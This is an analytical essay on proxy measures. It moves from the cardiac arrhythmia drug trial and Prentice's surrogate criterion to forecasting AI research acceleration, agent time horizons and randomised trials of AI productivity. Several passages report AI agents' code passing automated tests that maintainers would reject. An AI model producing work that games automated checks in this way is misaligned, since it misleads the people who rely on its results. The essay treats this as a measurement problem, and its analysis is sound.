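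Ho and colleagues found less cause for concern in 2025. They estimated models' capability separately from benchmarks that leading developers had reported and from benchmarks that none of them had. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were only 0.12 units higher, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large. But under their formula, 0.12 units corresponds to a factor of 1.6 in the time horizon, so the test could easily have missed an effect large enough to matter. The test also predates the models in the November 2026 study.

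### Effects that bypass the proxy

A proxy can fail even when nobody games it, if an intervention affects the target by another route. A well-known case comes from heart medicine. After a heart attack, people who have frequent extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors in the 1980s therefore prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, expecting this to prevent deaths.

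The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this on patients who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how doctors first gave 2,309 patients one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) to find one that worked. They found one for 1,727 patients (75%), and only these patients entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. A drug had therefore already improved the proxy in every patient in the comparison. The table gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months.

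| Outcome | On the drugs (730 patients) | On placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia or non-fatal cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7–8.5) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6–4.5) |

The investigators stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. A follow-up trial of moricizine also ended early. In its first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on the drug died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it.

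A drug's total effect is its effect through the proxy plus its effect by all other routes. Suppose that suppressing the extra beats would by itself have cut deaths from 3.0% to 2.0%. For deaths to reach 7.7%, the drugs must have added 5.7 percentage points by other routes. No study of untreated patients could have revealed this added harm, however strongly extra beats correlated with death, because the other routes existed only in people taking the drugs.

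*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the trial's result too broadly, to patients with heart conditions the trial had not studied.

### Prentice's criterion

In the year of the trial's first results, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition of a valid surrogate endpoint, the medical term for a proxy that stands in for the outcome of interest. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, required that a test for a treatment effect on the surrogate also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. In practice, this involves two conditions. The surrogate must help to predict the outcome, and once the surrogate is known, the treatment must make no further difference:

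risk of the outcome, given the surrogate and the treatment = risk of the outcome, given the surrogate alone

Correlation meets only the first condition. Under the second, two heart patients with the same history of extra beats would have the same risk of death whether or not they took one of the drugs. The drugs reduced extra beats, and fewer extra beats went with a lower risk of death, so treated patients would then have died less often. They actually died more often, so extra beats were not a valid surrogate for death in trials of these drugs.

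A surrogate can be valid for comparing some treatments but not others. Prentice suggested that blood pressure might substitute for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking history could help to evaluate education programmes that aim to prevent lung cancer, but would be useless for evaluating a preventive drug.

The second condition is also hard to meet. Prentice considered using diagnoses of "advanced" breast cancer instead of deaths to evaluate screening. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without such a diagnosis have almost no risk of dying from the disease. It also has to be narrow enough that, once women have the diagnosis, earlier screening no longer affects their risk of dying from it, so the two requirements conflict.

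Even a treatment that works entirely through the proxy can have the opposite effect from the one the proxy suggests. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) discusses several versions of this problem. Suppose a treatment raises the proxy by 3 points in half of patients, but the proxy has no effect on their health. In the other half, the treatment lowers the proxy by 1 point, and each point adds 2 units of health. On average, the treatment raises the proxy by 1 point and each point adds 1 unit of health, but the treatment lowers average health by 1 unit. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that such reversals can occur even when proxy and outcome are perfectly correlated.

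A new way of training AI models is a treatment in this sense. It might raise scores on short questions without helping on long tasks, or the reverse. A forecaster can apply Prentice's second condition by checking whether models trained in the new way have the same time horizons as older models with the same ECI. If they don't, the equation linking ECI to time horizon needs a separate term for the new method. Athey and colleagues ran this kind of test in the job-training study.

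### Surrogates that hold up across many trials

Some surrogates have good evidence behind them. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) explains that medical statisticians now ask for two kinds of correlation. Patients who do better on the surrogate should also do better on the final outcome, and, across randomised trials, treatments that improve the surrogate more should also improve the final outcome more. For the second correlation, each trial is one case in the calibration set.

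The two correlations can differ widely. Drug treatment before surgery removes every detectable trace of some breast tumours. Among 11,955 patients in 12 trials, those with this complete response had later events such as relapse or death at less than half the rate of the other patients. But across the trials, the treatments' effects on the response rate explained only 3% of the variance in their effects on those later events. Buyse and colleagues give several possible reasons. Patients with milder disease tend to do well on both measures whatever the treatment. Doctors may also treat patients more aggressively after a poor response, which helps the group with the less effective first drug catch up.

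In chronic kidney disease, the evidence is much stronger for one surrogate, the rate at which the kidneys lose filtering capacity. *eGFR slope as a primary endpoint for clinical trials of CKD progression* (Odler and Fu, 2024) describes an analysis of 186,312 people in 66 randomised trials of 17 treatments. Treatment effects on the three-year rate of decline predicted effects on kidney failure and similar outcomes with an R² of 0.97 (interval 0.82 to 1.00), according to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*. A treatment that slows the yearly loss by a further 0.75 millilitres per minute (for a standard body size) lowers the rate of those outcomes by about 23%. Where a treatment had no effect on the decline, its average effect on the outcomes was also close to zero, so there was little sign that treatments affected the outcomes other than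 through the surrogate.

A good surrogate measure can shorten the wait for results by years. For one type of early breast cancer, the time until relapse or death predicted treatment effects on survival with an R² of 0.85 across trials. It takes about six years for 20% of patients to relapse or die, and about 13 years for 20% to die.

A correlation can also weaken after it has been validated. In advanced bowel cancer, the time until the disease got worse was once an excellent surrogate for survival, with an R² of 0.98 across ten trials. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the R² was 0.46. Patients in the earlier trials had few options after the first treatment failed. As better second treatments became available, survival depended less on how long the first one had worked.

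## Forecasting what no test can score: research speed and real work

Nobody has a trusted measurement of some of the AI capabilities forecasters care about most, such as how fast AI research is moving or how often AI agents succeed at a company's ordinary work. Forecasters therefore can't calibrate a surrogate against measured outcomes, as doctors can once they have data on deaths or kidney failures, which may take years to collect. They have to rely on assumptions to link easier measurements to these capabilities.

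### From a benchmark slope to the speed of research

From August to October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

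The main public evidence is the slope of the AECI. Anthropic's method, which *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes, fits a line with one bend to the scores over time and compares the slopes on either side:

slope ratio = index points per year after the bend / index points per year before it

METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on the index since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

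A single jump can make the trend line steeper even if the underlying pace hasn't changed. Suppose progress continued at the old rate all year, except that one model released halfway through added an extra six months' worth at once. If that year's models were evenly spaced, a line fitted to them from the end of the old trend would be about 1.6 times as steep as before. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a jump of roughly that size. It raises the possibility that the model used more training compute than the trend would predict, in which case later models might return to a slower pace.

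METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, but that Anthropic's unreleased models do not. The best evidence against a single jump therefore comes from models that outsiders can't test. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

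The slope ratio is a ratio of capability progress only if a point on the AECI represents as much progress now as it did in 2024. The benchmarks behind the index are also increasingly saturated, and they mostly contain tasks with clear answers. When Epoch AI looked for an acceleration across several measures, it found one mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers have concentrated their training. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

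Getting from capability progress to the speed of researchers takes two more steps, which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out. If better algorithms accounted for a share s of the old growth in capability, and training compute, which accounted for the rest, keeps growing at its old pace, then doubling total progress requires algorithmic progress to speed up by a factor of

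1 + 1/s

This is 3 if algorithms accounted for half of the old growth and 2.5 if they accounted for two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally:

algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

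With experiment compute unchanged, doubling algorithmic progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates a labour speed-up of perhaps 10. This is equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work in one day, which is more valuable than having ten times as many researchers, because people in large teams slow each other down.

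The result depends heavily on the square root, which gives labour an exponent of 0.5. Speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of 2.5 would take only 3.7 times the labour with an exponent of 0.7, but 21 times with an exponent of 0.3. Cotra calls the figure of 10 very uncertain but notes that it is close to the speed-up of about 12 that Anthropic's staff informally reported for themselves.

Such reports are weak support. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the risk from automated research, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse. METR also cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

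The amount of code engineers produce is a more objective proxy, but it has the same problem. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were contributing eight times as much code per day as before, and said that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa argues in a July 2026 *Notes* entry that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code implies that individual researchers are more than twice as productive. The same measurement could therefore mean a speed-up of a little over 2 times or nearly 8 times, depending on how one assumes code output relates to productivity.

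### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic's models still can't make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training, although researchers told METR there were "signs of life".

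In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert METR's two figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or 1.74, while taking 80% of the extra progress gives 1.8. The estimate was high enough to change their forecasts considerably. They all now think AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. In August, even the one who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

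Readers can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to say that Anthropic had made redactions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had seen.

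The hidden evidence may not be decisive either. According to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers are unsure how to combine it. METR took no payment for the work. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed that person's work.

### A threshold at twice the old speed

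Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its own models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In Cotra's summary, overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI rather than growth in compute or other inputs.

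In August 2026, Anthropic published a document saying that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

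In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it might imminently meet the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already met it.

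An estimated slope ratio of 1.9 is too close to 2 for the AECI to show whether the true ratio is above 2. If METR's interval describes the only source of error, there is roughly a 40% chance that it is. More models would narrow the interval, but Anthropic still wouldn't know which analysis to use, and the analyses give results from 1.1 to 2.9.

The answer also depends on the baseline for today's progress. According to Cotra's summary, the policy uses a past rate, so total progress at twice that rate is enough if AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic's August statement, as Benzinga (2026) reported it, compared the work with how fast it would go without AI. Under METR's central guesses, the first ratio is about 2 and the second about 1.7, so the company could be at the threshold by the first definition but below it by the second.

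### Agents on real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that agents used in the company's own research now finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varies greatly with the type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve checking on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

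On METR's curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon. On a curve of that shape, the odds of success equal the 50% horizon divided by the length of the task. The odds are 3.76 for checking training runs and 0.33 for the difficult coding, so if the tasks are equally long, the horizon for checking training runs is 11 times the horizon for the coding. A link that predicts a single horizon from an index score can't be right for both.

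Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system could meet this definition and still fail at more than half of the tasks that take two to four hours. OpenAI also expected the pace of overall progress to rise less than the amount of code or the number of experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

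In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tested benchmark-based forecasts by converting models' ECI scores into METR-style time horizons and comparing them with the horizons implied by internal data from OpenAI and Google. The comparison also includes *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. All the horizons are for an 80% success rate.

| Source of the forecast | Forecast ÷ OpenAI's internal horizon | Forecast ÷ Google's internal horizon |
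|---|---|---|
| ECI scores of the same models | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI trend for the best models, 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |

The last row's forecast of 26.7 hours implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the same internal figures underlie the first row, the 80% horizons predicted from the ECI for the companies' own models were more than 6 hours. Naam concludes that such extrapolations badly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

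### Whether the two horizons measure the same thing

Naam responds to three objections: that the ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible.

The conversion into hours is a more likely source of error than the ECI scores. METR's highest measured 80% horizon on the older task suite was 3.1 hours, so a forecast of more than 6 hours extends the line beyond the data. An error in the ECI scores could not plausibly explain a factor of 33 on its own. That factor is about five doublings, which at the illustrative slope of 0.2 corresponds to 25 index points, about the difference between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.

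A lead by Anthropic can't explain the factor of 33 either, because that comparison uses the ECI scores of the companies' own models. It could help explain why the ratio for OpenAI rises from 33 to 133 when the forecast is for the best model from any developer.

Impossible tasks matter much more, because they have a large effect at 80% success. A researcher may ask an agent to reproduce a result that was a fluke, or to fix a fault with data that no longer exist. If a share k of the tasks is possible, and the curve for those tasks has the same shape as before, the success rate on tasks of length t is

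success rate = k × H / (H + t)

where H is the 50% horizon on possible tasks. The table shows what this does to the measured horizons.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | Measured 50% horizon, compared with none impossible | Measured 80% horizon, compared with none impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 50% |
| 15% | 70% | 25% |
| 19% | 62% | 5% |
| 20% | 60% | no such horizon |

When a fifth of the tasks are impossible, there is no task length short enough for the agent to succeed 80% of the time. METR's suite should contain few impossible tasks, since people completed most of the tasks when METR measured their length.

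OpenAI's figures fit this explanation. Suppose its agents succeed at 80% of 12-minute tasks and 46% of 2.8-hour tasks, 2.8 hours being the middle of the two-to-four-hour band on a logarithmic scale. The formula matches both figures if 15% of tasks are impossible and H is 3.4 hours. The 80% horizon on possible tasks would then be about 50 minutes, and the ECI forecast would be too long by a factor of 8 instead of 33. But two points aren't enough to confirm the formula, because a flatter curve with no impossible tasks fits them equally well. That curve would mean that agents are unreliable even on short work.

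The remaining factor of 8 could be partly due to a difference in how hours are counted. METR times people who are new to a task, while a company presumably counts the hours the work would take a researcher who already knows the project. If newcomers took three times as long, 6.6 of METR's hours would equal 2.2 of the company's, and the forecast would be too long by a factor of less than 3.

The standard of success also differs. An automatic scorer marks METR's runs, but a researcher who delegates a task wants a result good enough to use. METR's *Notes* also describes a March 2026 study of code that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, in which the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. If a model passes the tests on 80% of tasks and maintainers accept half of those solutions, its useful success rate is 40%. The odds of success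 fall from 4 to 0.67, which on the curve used above is equivalent to a horizon one-sixth as long.

These differences could account for most of the gap, in which case the two horizons measure different things. METR's horizon covers self-contained tasks that software can score, and the internal horizon covers whatever researchers choose to delegate. Naam is right that a forecaster can't treat the first as the second. But the internal figures aren't a neutral standard for capability either, because they also depend on which tasks researchers give to agents and how clearly they explain them.

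Naam's claim about growth is harder to support with the figures for longer tasks. If the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46% between March and the autumn, the horizon grew by 1.7 doublings under the formula with 15% impossible tasks, or 2.6 under the flatter curve. Over seven or eight months, that is one doubling every three to five months, similar to the 3.6 months METR found on its own tasks. Success on short tasks can't rise much once it is near the limit set by impossible tasks, so an 80% horizon could grow slowly even while agents improved quickly at longer work.

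Changes in what researchers delegate could distort the trend in either direction. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the progress. Researchers may also learn which requests work and stop making the others, which would exaggerate the progress.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR tried to narrow the gap between tests and real work by adding open-ended tasks in November 2026. These tasks are relevant to AI research but hard to score. Kinniment and colleagues report that models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks, and that models are also improving on the hard-to-score tasks.

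AI models remain much weaker at some tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often questioned what benchmarks measure, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended work.

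These results show that a high score on checkable tasks does not guarantee good judgement, but they don't yet give a way to predict judgement from those scores. If no model has produced a useful evaluation, the success rate is at the bottom of its curve, and a forecaster can't tell whether the models are six months or six years from the steep part. Scores for philosophical arguments are a more promising target because they can show partial progress. But people still have to set the standard, and expert judges may disagree, which makes the scores less reliable.

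Training may also widen the difference. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, is easiest to apply where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to a choice such as which research question to pursue, where success may take months to show. Forecasts based on a link fitted while models improved at both kinds of work could therefore start to overestimate their judgement.

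### Randomised trials

Researchers can measure the effect of AI on real work directly by randomly assigning people to work with or without it. In 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI tools for. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

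Benchmarks had suggested the opposite. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the latter had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes. On METR's curve, a model with that horizon should complete about a third of two-hour tasks, and tasks in the trial averaged roughly two hours. If each success had saved all the time a task takes and each failure had wasted none, the developers would have finished in about a third less time. Instead, they had to write instructions, wait for the model, and check or repair what it produced. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a follow-up in which agents attempted tasks from the trial on their own. The agents' code often passed the tests but rarely passed a manual review.

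The trial is also a reason to distrust reports of large speed-ups from staff at AI companies. The developers who took part were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down, even after finishing the work.

METR then began a larger trial with newer models. By November 2025 it included about 40 developers and 300 tasks (METR, 2025). In the raw results from February 2026, developers returning from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took about 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR nevertheless judges in its *Progress Report* (2026) that newer models speed developers up, and that the true effect was probably larger than the raw data suggest.

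The trial underestimated the effect because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI. They declined to take part or withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Suppose all tasks take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. It then saves 25% of the total time. If developers withhold half of the tasks that AI would speed up, only a third of the tasks in the trial benefit, and the measured saving falls to 17%.

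Many developers also run several agents at once. A developer who supervises two tasks in the same hour and records an hour for each counts that hour twice. METR now considers this type of trial unreliable and is looking at alternatives, such as analysing the records of what coding agents did. So a direct measurement of the target can become less reliable as the technology improves.

In a study published in February 2026, Active Site, a nonprofit research organisation, tested whether AI helps novices with practical laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted standard virology tasks. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

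Leading models already outscored expert virologists on written questions about laboratory problems, which had suggested a larger benefit. But the trial doesn't rule out a useful effect, because so few people finished that it would have missed a doubling of the completion rate about seven times in ten. On the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. A combined analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.
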